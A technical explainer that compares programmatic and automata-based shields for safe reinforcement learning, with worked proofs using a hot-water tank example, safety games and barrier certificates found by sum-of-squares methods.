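# Programmatic shields and automata-based shields compared

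## What a shield does and the two ways to build one

A shield checks each action a learned controller proposes, or limits the actions the controller may choose, so that a safety specification holds. A safety specification is a rule whose violations can always be detected after finitely many steps, such as a rule that a tank must not overflow or that a car must stay in its lane. The learned controller, called the policy, is usually a neural network that maps an observed state to an action. Engineers often train such networks by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that adjusts the network towards actions that earn more reward. This method does not guarantee safety. Penalizing unsafe actions helps, but the trained policy may still choose them, as Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

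There are at least two ways to build a shield. A programmatic shield pairs a short program over real-valued state variables with an invariant that proves the program safe. An automata-based shield is a finite-state machine, computed from a game between the controller and its environment, that lists or enforces the safe actions.

### The control loop

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses a hot-water tank as its running example. The tank holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Once a second, the policy reads the tank's state and sets the inflow valve to open or closed. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, and the outflow is between 0 and 1 litres per second. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The heater's energy use depends on the water level in a way nobody knows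 in advance, which is why the policy is learned.

When the system is in a state $s$, the policy picks an action $a$, the environment contributes a disturbance $d$, and the next state is $s' = f(s, a, d)$. For the tank, the disturbance is the exact inflow through the open valve and the exact outflow, which the controller does not choose. In one second, the level rises by 0 to 2 litres if the valve is open and falls by 0 to 1 litre if it is closed.

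The unsafe set contains every state that breaks the rule. Here, that means any level at or below 0 or at or above 100 litres, and any valve change that comes too early. The water level alone is not enough to apply this rule, so the state must also record the valve's position and how many more seconds it has to stay there. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) gives the starker example of a car one metre from a wall, which is safe if parked but unsafe at high speed.

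### Why testing cannot settle it

Tests run a policy from only some starting states, against some disturbances, for a limited time, so they can't prove that it will stay safe forever from every starting state and under every disturbance.

The gap matters because failures can be rare. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Magill and colleagues, 2019) tested 15 trained networks in 1,000 simulated runs each, with each run covering 50 seconds. A network that controlled a platoon of four cars failed 8 times. At that rate, a tester who stopped after 100 runs would have had about a 45% chance of seeing no failure. Seven of the other networks never failed. That is decent evidence that they fail in fewer than about 0.3% of such runs, but it doesn't show how they behave after 50 seconds or under sequences of disturbances that the simulator almost never generates.

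Even a more sophisticated search for failures gives no guarantee when it finds none, whereas verification aims at a proof that covers every execution (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026, *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*). Zhu and colleagues found that the best network verifiers of their day were ineffective at verifying the neural network itself, at least over an unlimited time horizon and with complex dynamics. Shielding avoids this problem by proving something about a simpler object, without examining the network.

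### Where the controller can stay safe

The proof needs a model of the system, and an absolute guarantee needs a worst-case model. For each state $s$ and action $a$, such a model gives the set $T(s,a)$ of all next states that might follow, without their probabilities. The set must include every outcome that occurs in reality, though it may also include some that never do. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) states that methods with hard guarantees apply only where such a model is available.

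A shield that guards against the worst case treats rare events the same as common ones, so it can forbid actions that would almost always turn out well. Some shields therefore work with probabilities. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes a tool that can compute the risk of each action in each state and block actions whose risk is above a chosen threshold. This guarantee is weaker and usually covers only a limited number of steps, because a small risk repeated forever becomes a near certainty.

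Avoiding the unsafe set for one more second is not enough. Suppose the tank holds 96 litres and the valve opened a second ago. Nothing has gone wrong yet, but the valve must stay open for two more seconds, up to 4 more litres may flow in, and the tank may overflow whatever the policy does. The safe states worth having are those from which some choice of actions keeps the system safe for ever. A set $C$ of such states is a controlled invariant set. It contains no unsafe state, and for every $s$ in $C$ there is an action $a$ with

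$$T(s,a) \subseteq C.$$

The order of choices matters here: the controller commits to $a$ before it learns the disturbance.

For the tank, the largest such set follows from arithmetic. Let $x$ be the level and $j$ the number of seconds the valve must still keep its setting. The set contains the levels $0 < x < 100 - 2j$ when the valve is open and $j < x < 100$ when it is closed. Opening a closed valve may add 6 litres before the controller can close it again, so the controller may open it only below 94 litres. This agrees with the shield that Alshiekh and colleagues computed, which works in whole litres and blocks opening above 93.

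A largest controlled invariant set always exists because the union of two controlled invariant sets is also controlled invariant, as *Computing Robust Controlled Invariant Sets of Linear Systems* (2016) notes. An action that keeps the system inside either set also keeps it inside the union. Outside the largest set, the controller can lose the ability to guarantee safety well before the system reaches an unsafe state. *Scalable Computation of Controlled Invariant Sets for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2020) describes a computation that removes states in rounds. From any state removed by round $k$, the disturbance can force the system into the unsafe set within $k$ steps.

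Given a controlled invariant set $C$, safety follows by induction. If the system starts in $C$ and the shield allows only actions whose every possible outcome lies in $C$, the system remains in $C$ after every step. The definition of $C$ guarantees that at least one such action is always available. The argument doesn't depend on the policy, so the network can be arbitrarily large and opaque, and its designers can retrain it without redoing the proof.

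### Two ways to find the set

Both kinds of shield compute a controlled invariant set, but they differ in how they find it and how much of the largest such set it covers.

The automata-based construction first replaces the real system with a finite model, for example by sorting water levels into whole litres. It then solves a game on that model, in which one player picks the actions and the other picks the outcomes. The solution is the winning region, the set of states from which the first player can avoid bad states forever. This is the largest controlled invariant set of the finite model. It may be smaller than the largest such set for the real tank, because a coarse model allows jumps in water level that never happen in the tank.

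The programmatic construction keeps the real-valued state and starts from one particular program. It searches for an inductive invariant, which is a set that contains all initial states and no unsafe state, and that the system never leaves while the program controls it. Any such set is a controlled invariant set, since the program supplies the required action in every state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) similarly pairs a simple linear backup controller with a set that the system never leaves under that controller.

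The size of the set depends on both the program and the proof. Suppose a program opens the valve below 50 litres and closes it at 50 or above, whenever the valve is free to move. If the level starts between 47 and 56 litres with the valve free, it stays in that range forever, because three seconds of inflow add at most 6 litres to a level below 50, and three seconds without inflow remove at most 3 litres from a level of 50 or more. The range therefore yields a valid proof of safety, but a shield that enforced it would stop a policy from running the tank at 20 litres, which is safe and might save energy. The same program also never leaves the much larger set worked out above, so a proof based on that set would give the policy far more freedom.

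This trade-off is between soundness and permissiveness. A shield is sound if it never allows an action that could lead to a violation under the model. Its permissiveness is how much of the truly safe behaviour it leaves to the policy. Krasowski and colleagues express the relation as nested sets, where the actions a method can prove safe are a subset of the safe actions, which are a subset of all actions.

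Soundness alone is easy to achieve. In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) give the example of a crossing where the two roads must never both have a green light. A shield that kept every light red would be sound, but no car could ever cross. They therefore also require minimum interference, meaning that the shield changes an output only when necessary and as little as possible. A shield built by solving a safety game can meet this requirement exactly. Cano and colleagues describe a maximally permissive shield as one that disables an action only when allowing it would make safety impossible to guarantee. Whether safety can be guaranteed is judged against the model, so a crude model can still make a maximally permissive shield strict in practice. A programmatic shield has no such optimality result. Zhu and colleagues report that invariants built from higher-degree polynomials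 tend to be more permissive but take longer to find.

### Filtering actions or replacing them

A shield can act before or after the policy chooses an action. In pre-shielding, also called preemptive shielding or action masking, the shield gives the policy a list of safe actions to choose from. In post-shielding, also called action replacement, the shield lets a safe action pass and substitutes another for an unsafe one. When the tank is at 95 litres and the valve is closed, both methods keep it closed. A pre-shield offers the policy only "closed", while a post-shield replaces a proposed "open" with "closed" before it reaches the valve.

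Filtering leaves the final decision with the policy, but it needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions. Könighofer and colleagues mention that two widely used algorithms, proximal policy optimization and deep Q-learning, have versions that do. Filtering also suits small sets of actions best, such as the two settings of a valve. A steering angle can take infinitely many values, which no shield can list one by one. Replacement has to check only the action the policy proposes, and it works with a finished policy that won't be retrained. The programmatic shields of Zhu and colleagues use replacement, with the verified program supplying the substitute action. Automata-based shields can use either method.

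A shield that uses replacement can substitute a fixed action such as braking, the safest action available, or the safe action that the policy rates highest. A variant called projection picks the safe action closest to the rejected one. During training, the designer must also choose which action gets credit for the reward. Könighofer and colleagues advise crediting the action that the shield executed. Alshiekh and colleagues also consider punishing the rejected action, and Krasowski and colleagues found that a penalty of this kind improved training. In Krasowski and colleagues' experiments, replacement did best on average across five learning algorithms, though they tried only two tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor.

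Wherever the shield sits, it has to run fast enough for the machine. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), a working filter must meet the control deadline, use an up-to-date estimate of the state and have a feasible alternative ready.

### Origins

Shields of this kind began in hardware design. Bloem and colleagues wanted to enforce a few critical properties on circuits too complex to verify, and their shield had to correct a wrong output at once, without halting the circuit or waiting to see what came next. Two years later, Alshiekh and colleagues applied the idea to reinforcement learning, so that a policy could obey its safety specification even while it was still learning. Zhu and colleagues introduced the programmatic version in 2019, for systems with continuous states and actions. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* links shielding to supervisory control theory, a framework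 from the 1980s in which a high-level controller disables some actions of a lower-level one. It also credits Nathan Fulton and André Platzer with independently developing a similar method based on a theorem prover. Pranger and Könighofer write that shielding has seen few applications in reinforcement learning research, which they attribute to a lack of convenient tools and to the expertise needed to write a formal model.

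### Four questions

The choice between the two constructions depends on how much safe behaviour each one rules out by simplifying the real system, which safety specifications it can enforce, how quickly the computation needed to build it grows with the size of the system, and what it guarantees under which assumptions.

In a survey, Manganaris and colleagues rank methods for verifying learned policies. Those that use finite models support the richest specifications but suffer from an explosion in the number of states, while those that use functions like the invariants above support only a few forms of rule. We can expect roughly the same pattern for shields, though it may not hold fully because shielding a policy is easier than verifying it.

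A proof can establish that a shield is sound for its model, whether shields can enforce a certain kind of rule, and how the computation required grows in the worst case. Experiments are needed to measure how often a shield interrupts a typical policy, how much the interruptions reduce reward, and whether the computation finishes in an afternoon on a system of realistic size. Neither a proof nor a simulation that uses the same equations can show whether the model fits the machine, because both are built on that model.

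## Proofs: how a safety game yields a finite-state shield

Alshiekh and colleagues compute a shield from a safety specification and a finite model of the environment. They write both as automata, combine them into a game between the controller and the environment, and find the states from which the controller can win. The shield allows exactly the actions that keep the game in those states. Their hot-water tank example is small enough to work through by hand.

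### The specification as an automaton

The specification starts as a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for rules about sequences of events. Two of its operators are enough for the tank. $G$ means "at every step from now on" and $X$ means "at the next step", where a step lasts one second. The formula has four parts, all of which must hold:

$$
\begin{aligned}
&G(\text{level} > 0)\\
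&G(\text{level} < 100)\\
&G\big((\text{open} \wedge X\,\text{close}) \rightarrow (XX\,\text{close} \wedge XXX\,\text{close})\big)\\
&G\big((\text{close} \wedge X\,\text{open}) \rightarrow (XX\,\text{open} \wedge XXX\,\text{open})\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

The third line applies when a valve is open now and closed at the next step. The valve must then stay closed for two more steps, for a total of three seconds. The fourth line is the same rule for opening.

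A safety automaton checks a run against such a formula as the run happens. It has a finite set of states $Q$, with a subset $F$ of safe states. At each step it reads one action and one observation and moves to a new state. A run satisfies the specification exactly when the automaton never leaves $F$. Every LTL formula that expresses a safety specification can be translated into such an automaton, and Alshiekh and colleagues take the translation from earlier work by Kupferman and Vardi.

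The tank's automaton has six safe states and an error state. The safe states record what the valve has done recently:

- closed and free to change
- opened one second ago
- opened two seconds ago
- open and free to change
- closed one second ago
- closed two seconds ago

If the valve opened one second ago and the automaton now reads "close", it moves to the error state. It also moves there if the tank is empty or full. The automaton never leaves the error state, because later events cannot undo a violation.

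These states give the shield the memory that the valve rule requires. Cano and colleagues prove that, for any given length, some rule needs a memory that long. For every $k \geq 2$ they build a game that a controller can win by remembering the last $k$ states, but not the last $k-1$. The environment shows the controller a 0 or a 1, the game passes through $k-1$ identical cells, and the controller must then repeat the digit.

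### A finite model of the environment

A second automaton, the abstraction, describes how water moves, which the specification automaton does not cover. Alshiekh and colleagues assume that the real environment is a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to the possible next states with fixed probabilities. The process may have infinitely many states, but an observer function maps each state to one of finitely many labels. The abstraction reads actions and labels, and it must stay within its own safe set $F_M$ on every run that the real environment can produce. This makes it a worst-case model without the process's probabilities.

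For the tank, the label is the water level rounded down to a whole litre. The abstraction has one state for each level from 0 to 99, and an error state for impossible events. A second later, a tank at level $i$ may be at $i$, $i+1$ or $i+2$ if the valve is open, and at $i$ or $i-1$ if it is closed. These moves cover everything the real tank can do. For example, a tank that holds at least 3 but less than 4 litres and loses at most 1 ends up at level 2 or 3. A jump from 40 to 60 litres in one second sends the abstraction to its error state.

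Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, put the same tank into one formula. If $s$ is the level, $n$ the inflow and $m$ the outflow, all in whole litres, the next level is

$$s' = \max(0, \min(s + n - m,\ 100)),$$

where $n$ is 1 or 2 if the valve is open and 0 if it is closed, and $m$ is 0 or 1.

### The product game

The game runs both automata side by side. Each of its states is a pair $(q, m)$, where $q$ is a state of the specification automaton and $m$ a state of the abstraction. An action and a label move both components at once. The safe states of the game are

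$$F^g = (F \times Q_M) \cup (Q \times (Q_M \setminus F_M)),$$

where $Q_M$ is the set of all states of the abstraction. The part before the union sign contains the pairs in which nobody has yet broken the specification. The part after it contains the pairs in which the environment has done something that the abstraction rules out. The controller wins in that case, because it has to succeed only against environments that fit the model. Alechina and Logan, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Shields*, a set of lecture slides, call this choice debatable.

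Alshiekh and colleagues merge all violations into a single error state and all impossible events into a single "paradise state" from which the controller always wins. For the tank, this leaves 602 states, made up of six valve histories times 100 levels, plus the two merged states.

The players take turns, and the order matters. In Alshiekh and colleagues' formal definition, the environment picks a label and then the controller picks an action. This convention comes from the hardware shields of Bloem and colleagues. Their traffic-light controller receives a signal indicating whether an emergency vehicle is approaching before it sets the lights, so the environment naturally goes first.

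That order also works for the tank if the label is the present level. In Alshiekh and colleagues' diagrams, however, the label is the level that results from the action. A controller that saw this label first would know in advance whether anyone was about to draw water, and at level 1 it could keep the valve closed whenever nobody was. With such labels the controller has to move first, as it does in the games of Könighofer and colleagues and of Waga and colleagues. An action is then safe only if safety can still be guaranteed after every label that might follow.

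### Computing the winning region

A short algorithm finds the winning region $W$, from which the controller can stay in $F^g$ for ever, by deleting states.

1. Start with $W_0 = F^g$.
2. Delete from $W_k$ every state in which each action has at least one label that leads outside $W_k$. Call the remaining set $W_{k+1}$.
3. If step 2 deleted nothing, stop and return $W = W_k$. Otherwise repeat step 2 with $W_{k+1}$.

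Write $\delta(g,a,l)$ for the state that follows $g$ after action $a$ and label $l$. Step 2 is then

$$W_{k+1} = \{\, g \in W_k : \text{there is an } a \text{ such that } \delta(g,a,l) \in W_k \text{ for every } l \,\}.$$

If the environment moves first, the only change is that the two conditions swap places, so the algorithm deletes every state in which some label leaves the controller no action that stays inside.

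Alechina and Logan give an example with three states, 0, 1 and 2, of which only 2 is unsafe. The controller can "stay" or "go". In state 1 the environment can respond to either action by moving to state 2, so the first round removes state 1. The controller can stay in state 0. The winning region is therefore state 0 alone, and its only safe action is "stay".

The algorithm always stops, because the game has finitely many states and every round except the last deletes at least one. The winning region it returns is the largest controlled invariant set of the finite model. Let $C$ be any set of safe states in which the controller always has an action that keeps it in $C$. If $C$ lies inside $W_k$, that action also keeps the controller inside $W_k$, so step 2 deletes no member of $C$. By induction, no round deletes a member of $C$, so the winning region contains $C$.

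An efficient program works backwards from the states it has just deleted instead of scanning every state again in each round. Whenever a state becomes unsafe, Cano and colleagues' program removes the individual actions that might lead to it, and any state that loses its last action becomes unsafe too. The program can remove each action from each state only once. Methods of this kind take time proportional to the number of transitions in the game, according to *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* (2022).

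If the algorithm deletes the initial state, no controller can guarantee the specification in the model, so the specification is unrealizable and no shield exists. This would happen to the tank if the valve had to keep each setting for 50 seconds. Opening it could then add 100 litres, which would be unsafe at any level, but keeping it closed could let the tank run dry. The algorithm would delete every state except paradise. Könighofer and colleagues write that the practical solution is to lower the safety requirements where possible.

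### The tank solved by hand

With three seconds, almost every state of the tank game is winning. There are 600 pairs of a valve history and a level, but the six with level 0 are unused because a fall to level 0 leads to the error state. The remaining 594 pairs have levels from 1 to 99.

Round 1 deletes the six states from which the environment can cause a violation within one second, whatever the controller does. If the valve opened one or two seconds ago, it must stay open, and up to 2 more litres will flow in, so the round deletes levels 98 and 99 in both cases. If the valve closed one or two seconds ago, it must stay closed, and the tank may lose a litre, so the round deletes level 1 in both cases.

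Round 2 deletes three more states, because each may lead in one second to a state that round 1 deleted. If the valve opened one second ago and the level is 96 or 97, then a second later the valve will have been open for two seconds and the level may be 98 or 99. If the valve closed one second ago and the level is 2, then a second later the level may be 1, with another second to wait.

Round 3 deletes nothing, because every remaining state that might lead to a deleted one has a valve that is free to change, and the controller can avoid the deleted state by choosing the other setting. So nine of the 594 states are losing. The table gives the result, with levels in whole litres.

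| Valve | Winning levels | Shield allows "open" at | Shield allows "close" at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, free to change | 1–99 | 1–93 | 2–99 |
| Opened 1 second ago | 1–95 | 1–95 | never |
| Opened 2 seconds ago | 1–97 | 1–97 | never |
| Open, free to change | 1–99 | 1–97 | 4–99 |
| Closed 1 second ago | 3–99 | never | 3–99 |
| Closed 2 seconds ago | 2–99 | never | 2–99 |

Both limits that Alshiekh and colleagues report appear here. The upper limit is 93 because three seconds of inflow may add up to 6 litres. The tank reaches at most 99 from level 93, but may reach 100 from level 94.

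Closing an open valve commits the controller to three seconds without inflow, during which the tank may lose $3 \times 1 = 3$ litres. From level 4 the tank falls to 1 at worst, but from level 3 it may reach 0. Alshiekh and colleagues describe the resulting rule as opening the valve when the water gets too low, until the level reaches 4. More exactly, a valve that is already open must stay open below level 4, while a closed valve that is free to change does not have to open until the level falls to 1. It can wait that long because opening takes effect at once, and an inflow of at least 1 litre makes up for an outflow of at most 1.

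### From the winning region to the shield

For each state $g$ in the winning region, let

$$\text{Safe}(g) = \{\, a : \delta(g,a,l) \in W \text{ for every } l \,\}.$$

A pre-shield outputs the whole set $\text{Safe}(g)$. A post-shield receives a proposed action $a$ and outputs

$$
\begin{cases}
a & \text{if } a \in \text{Safe}(g),\\
a' & \text{otherwise,}
\end{cases}
$$

where $a'$ is some member of $\text{Safe}(g)$ that the designer has fixed in advance for that state. If the policy submits a ranked list of actions instead, the post-shield executes the first safe one and picks an action from outside the list only if every action on it is unsafe.

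Both variants are finite-state machines with the same states as the game. After each step, the shield reads the action the system executed and the label that followed, then moves to the matching state. When a post-shield corrects an action, it therefore updates its state using the corrected action instead of the rejected one.

Shielding a policy that controls a tank is simpler than shielding hardware, because the policy reads the real state every second and its shield doesn't have to infer it. In Bloem and colleagues' traffic example, suppose the farm road has a green light and a faulty circuit outputs green for the highway as well. The shield can correct the output to green for the farm road alone or to red for both roads. These corrections lead to different states of the specification automaton, and the shield cannot determine which output a correct circuit would have given. It therefore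 tracks both possibilities until later outputs rule one out.

The shield can often be smaller than the game. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest removing every state that the game cannot reach from its initial state. If the specification only forbids certain labels, for example by requiring that the tank never run dry, its automaton has a single safe state, and the shield needs only the states of the abstraction. If the latest label also determines the abstraction's state, the shield needs no memory and is a table of the safe actions for each label.

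Alshiekh and colleagues also show that a shield preserves a learning algorithm's convergence. The shield and environment together form another Markov decision process, whose states pair an environment state with a shield state. An algorithm that converges on every Markov decision process therefore converges on this one. The argument requires that the policy has access to the shield's state and that the shield's rule for replacing actions stays fixed.

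### Why the shield never runs out of actions

The correctness proof must show that the shield always has an action available and that no run under the shield breaks the specification. The proof assumes that the initial state lies in $W$.

Take any state $g$ in $W$. If $\text{Safe}(g)$ were empty, every action in $g$ would have a label that leads outside $W$. Step 2 would then have deleted $g$ before the algorithm stopped, so $g$ would not be in $W$. Therefore $\text{Safe}(g)$ contains at least one action.

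The rest is the same induction as for any controlled invariant set. The game starts in $W$, and every action in $\text{Safe}(g)$ keeps it there. Every state in $W$ is safe, so the specification automaton can reach its error state only after the abstraction has reached its own. As long as the environment behaves as the abstraction allows, the abstraction never reaches its error state, so the specification automaton doesn't either.

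*Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* states the same fact in graph-theoretic terms. The deleted states and the error state together form the environment's attractor, the set of states from which the environment can force the game into the error state. From any state outside the attractor, the environment has no move that leads in, and the other player always has a move that stays out. That move is an action the shield leaves available.

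### Why every blocked action is a real danger in the model

To prove minimal interference, suppose the shield blocks action $a$ in a state $g$ of the winning region $W$. Then some label $l$ takes the game from $g$ to a state $h$ outside $W$. The abstraction must allow $l$, because a label it rules out would lead to the paradise state, which is in $W$.

It remains to show that the environment can force a violation from $h$. The error state has rank 0, and the rank of every deleted state is the number of the round that deleted it. Round $k$ deletes a state only if each action has at least one label that leads to a state of lower rank. The environment answers every action with such a label, so the rank falls with each step, and the game reaches the error state from a state of rank $k$ after at most $k$ steps. *Games on Graphs* (2024) uses such a ranking to prove that these games are determined,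 which means that from every state one of the two players has a winning strategy.

So once the policy has taken $a$, an environment that fits the abstraction can force a violation, whatever the controller or shield does later. Any other shield that is sound for every environment the abstraction allows must also block $a$.

The environment in this argument reacts to the controller's moves like an opponent, which real tanks do not do. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore replace it with a random environment, a Markov decision process in which every next state that the abstraction allows is equally likely. Any finite sequence of events that the abstraction permits then has some chance of occurring, including the sequence that leads to the violation. This process is also consistent with everything the shield has observed so far, so the shield cannot rule it out.

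Closing an open valve when the tank is at level 3 leads to a violation if the level falls in each of the next three seconds. With the valve closed, the level either falls by one or stays the same each second. If both are equally likely, the tank runs dry with probability $(1/2)^3 = 1/8$. Waga and colleagues use the same odds for the outflow in their version of the tank.

The shield therefore never interferes with a policy that is safe in every environment the abstraction allows. If such a policy chose a blocked action, one of those environments could force a violation, so the policy would not be safe in all of them.

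This combination of full safety and least interference depends on the specification forbidding every violation. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that no shield can offer both when the specification tolerates violations up to a certain probability. In their counterexample the limit is 50%, and the system moves to one of two states with equal probability. Each state has a risky action that always ends in a violation. A policy that takes the risky action in only one state causes a violation half the time, which the limit permits, but a policy that takes it in both always causes one. The shield has access only to the state the system has reached, not to what the policy would have done in the other, so it must either block some acceptable policies or let an unacceptable one through. This problem does not arise when every violation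 is forbidden, because the shield can then block any action that could lead to one, regardless of what the policy would do in other states.

### Minimal only for the abstraction

The proof establishes that some environment allowed by the abstraction could force a violation. That environment need not be the real one.

Suppose the tank holds 3.5 litres and the valve is open and free to change. Closing it is safe, since three seconds of outflow leave at least 0.5 litres. The shield still blocks this action because it receives only "level 3" as input, and a tank with exactly 3 litres, which is also at "level 3", could run dry. A policy that closes the valve only above 3 litres might therefore never break the specification on the real tank and still be corrected by the shield.

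The same rounding does not make the shield too strict at the top of the tank. A level that rounds down to 93 is below 94, and 6 more litres leave it below 100, so the shield allows opening at every level where it is safe. The bottom differs because level 0 includes both an empty tank, which is a violation, and one that holds half a litre, which is not, whereas no amount that rounds down to 99 is a violation.

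Overcautious bounds have a similar effect. If the pipes in a particular house could never draw more than half a litre per second, closing the valve at 3 litres would be safe there, but a shield computed with Alshiekh and colleagues' method from the original bound of 1 litre per second would block that action. The shield would still be minimally interfering in the sense of the proof, because the abstraction includes a tank that loses a full litre every second.

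## Proofs: how a verified program and its invariant yield a shield

The proofs in the programmatic construction work directly with real numbers, so volumes don't have to be rounded to whole litres. Zhu and colleagues start from a trained network and look for a much simpler program that behaves like it. They then search for an invariant that proves the program safe. If the proof covers only some of the initial states, they fit and verify another program for the rest. The finished shield consists of these programs and their invariants.

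### Fitting a program to the network

The designer first supplies a template, which is a program with unknown coefficients. For a system with two state variables $x$ and $y$, it can be as simple as

$$P_\theta(x,y) = \theta_1 x + \theta_2 y.$$

A simple template helps the later proof. If the equations of motion are polynomials, they remain polynomials after this program replaces the action.

The algorithm finds the coefficients by random search. It scores each candidate program on simulated runs. In every safe state of a run, the score drops by the distance between the program's action and the network's. In an unsafe state, it drops by a very large constant instead. To improve the current coefficients $\theta$, the algorithm draws a random direction $\delta$, scores the two programs a small distance $\nu$ away on either side, and moves towards the better one:

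$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\frac{\text{score}(\theta + \nu\delta) - \text{score}(\theta - \nu\delta)}{\nu}\,\delta.$$

The constant $\alpha$ controls the size of the move. The search ends when the coefficients settle.

The program is made to imitate the network because the network already controls the system well, so a program that resembles it will probably do a decent job too. The resemblance doesn't prove that the program is safe. If the resemblance is poor, the shield's fallback program will be clumsy, but a proof of that program's safety is just as valid.

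### Three conditions on the certificate

If we ignore disturbances for now, each state $s$ has one successor $s' = f(s, P(s))$ under a fixed program $P$. For a physical system, Zhu and colleagues compute $s'$ by applying the current rate of change over a short, fixed time step, so the proof applies to this step-by-step model.

They then look for a function $E$ that assigns a number to every state and satisfies three conditions:

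$$
\begin{aligned}
&E(s) > 0 &&\text{for every unsafe state } s,\\
&E(s) \le 0 &&\text{for every initial state } s,\\
&E(s') \le E(s) &&\text{for every transition from } s \text{ to } s'.
\end{aligned}
$$

Suppose a run $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$ satisfies all three conditions. Then $E(s_0) \le 0$. By the third condition, $E(s_{k+1}) \le E(s_k)$ at every step, so $E(s_k) \le 0$ for every $k$. An unsafe state has $E > 0$, so the run never reaches one. The set $\{s : E(s) \le 0\}$ is therefore an inductive invariant of the program.

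Functions of this kind are called barrier certificates. In *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, Prajna and Jadbabaie used them to prove safety without computing which states a system can reach, which is often the hard part. In one example, the initial set contains part of a path that leads away from an equilibrium, so no computation of reachable states over a finite time can verify safety exactly, but a fourth-degree polynomial barrier certificate does verify it.

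### Non-increase is more than an invariant needs

The third condition applies to every transition, including those that start where $E$ is positive, which a safe run never visits. It also forbids $E$ from rising from $-9$ to $-8$, although both values are on the safe side of zero. An invariant needs only the weaker condition

$$E(s) \le 0 \ \Rightarrow\ E(s') \le 0.$$

A system with one variable illustrates the difference. Each step takes $s$ to $s/2 + 1$, which halves the distance from $s$ to 2. The initial states lie between $-1$ and $1$, and every state with $|s| > 3$ is unsafe. The system is safe because it moves towards 2 without crossing it. The function $E(s) = s^2 - 9$ satisfies the weaker condition, because every state between $-3$ and $3$ has a successor between $-0.5$ and $2.5$. It violates the original condition, because $E$ rises from $-9$ to $-8$ when the system moves from $s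 = 0$ to $s = 1$.

No quadratic function satisfies the original conditions here. Every run converges to 2, so a function that never increases along a run must have its lowest value at 2. A quadratic is symmetric about its lowest point, so $E(-1)$ would equal $E(5)$. The conditions rule this out because $-1$ is an initial state and $5$ is an unsafe one.

A fourth-degree polynomial can be lopsided enough to work. With $u = s - 2$, one that meets all three conditions is

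$$E = u^4 + 6u^3 + 10u^2 - 10.$$

It is at most $-1$ on the initial states and at least $7$ on the unsafe ones.

The stricter condition is worth accepting because it makes certificates easier to find. If two functions never increase along any transition, neither does any weighted average of them. Weighted averages also preserve the other two conditions, so the set of valid certificates is convex, and there are efficient optimization methods for searching convex sets. Under the weaker condition, the set need not be convex. Wooding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics*, note that polynomial methods often impose the condition on all states for this kind of convenience.

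There are compromises. One is to fix a constant $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 and require

$$E(s') \le \lambda E(s).$$

This still keeps $E$ non-positive once it is non-positive, and the set of certificates is still convex for a fixed $\lambda$. Prajna and Jadbabaie use a condition of this form for systems that jump from one mode to another. In the example above, $E(s) = s^2 - 9$ satisfies it with $\lambda = 1/2$, so the quadratic certificate works again. Wooding and colleagues instead let $E$ rise up to $k-1$ times, by at most $\epsilon$ each time, as long as it is no higher after $k$ steps than before them. They then require $E$ to exceed $(k-1)\epsilon$ on the unsafe states.

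### Finding the polynomial with sums of squares

Zhu and colleagues search for $E$ by fixing its degree and leaving its coefficients unknown. A polynomial of degree 4 in two variables, for example, has 15 coefficients. The conditions require some polynomials to be non-negative everywhere and others to be non-negative only on a given region. Checking whether a polynomial is non-negative is NP-hard from degree 4 upwards, so no efficient general method is known.

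An easier sufficient test is to write the polynomial as a sum of squares. A square is never negative, so neither is a sum of them. For the fourth-degree certificate above, non-increase requires $E(u) - E(u/2)$ to be non-negative. It equals

$$\tfrac{15}{16}u^4 + \tfrac{21}{4}u^3 + \tfrac{15}{2}u^2 = \tfrac{15}{16}\,(u^2 + 2.8u)^2 + 0.15\,u^2,$$

and anyone can check this proof by multiplying out the right-hand side.

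A computer finds such expressions by solving a matrix problem. *A Tutorial on Sum of Squares Techniques for Systems Analysis* (Papachristodoulou and Prajna) explains that a polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when it can be written as $z^{\mathsf T} Q z$. Here $z$ is a list of products of the variables, such as $u$ and $u^2$, and $Q$ is a positive semidefinite matrix, meaning that $v^{\mathsf T} Q v \ge 0$ for every vector $v$. Matching the coefficients of the polynomial with those of $z^{\mathsf T} Q z$ gives linear equations for the entries of $Q$. Finding a positive semidefinite matrix that satisfies linear equations is a semidefinite program, a standard problem with efficient solvers. The unknown coefficients of $E$ also enter the equations linearly, so the solver can find $E$ and its proof together.

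The conditions on unsafe and initial states apply only to part of the space. Suppose the inequality $g(s) \ge 0$ describes an unsafe region. The solver looks for a second polynomial $m$, itself a sum of squares, such that

$$E(s) - \varepsilon - m(s)\,g(s)$$

is a sum of squares for some small $\varepsilon > 0$. Inside the region, $m(s)g(s)$ is non-negative, so $E(s)$ is at least $\varepsilon$. Outside it, $g$ is negative and the expression leaves $E$ free to be negative too. The same trick handles the initial states.

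It also explains why the weaker invariant condition is awkward. Restricting non-increase to the boundary of $\{E \le 0\}$ requires a multiplier for $E$ itself, and since both are unknown, their product is no longer linear in the unknowns. Prajna and Jadbabaie therefore fix one of the two, solve for the other, and then swap. In one example with three state variables, their first search, with the multiplier set to zero, proves safety for disturbances of size up to 0.005. The next two rounds raise this to 0.625 and then to 1. The strict condition can evidently miss safety proofs for much larger disturbances, though alternating may also stall before it finds the best certificate.

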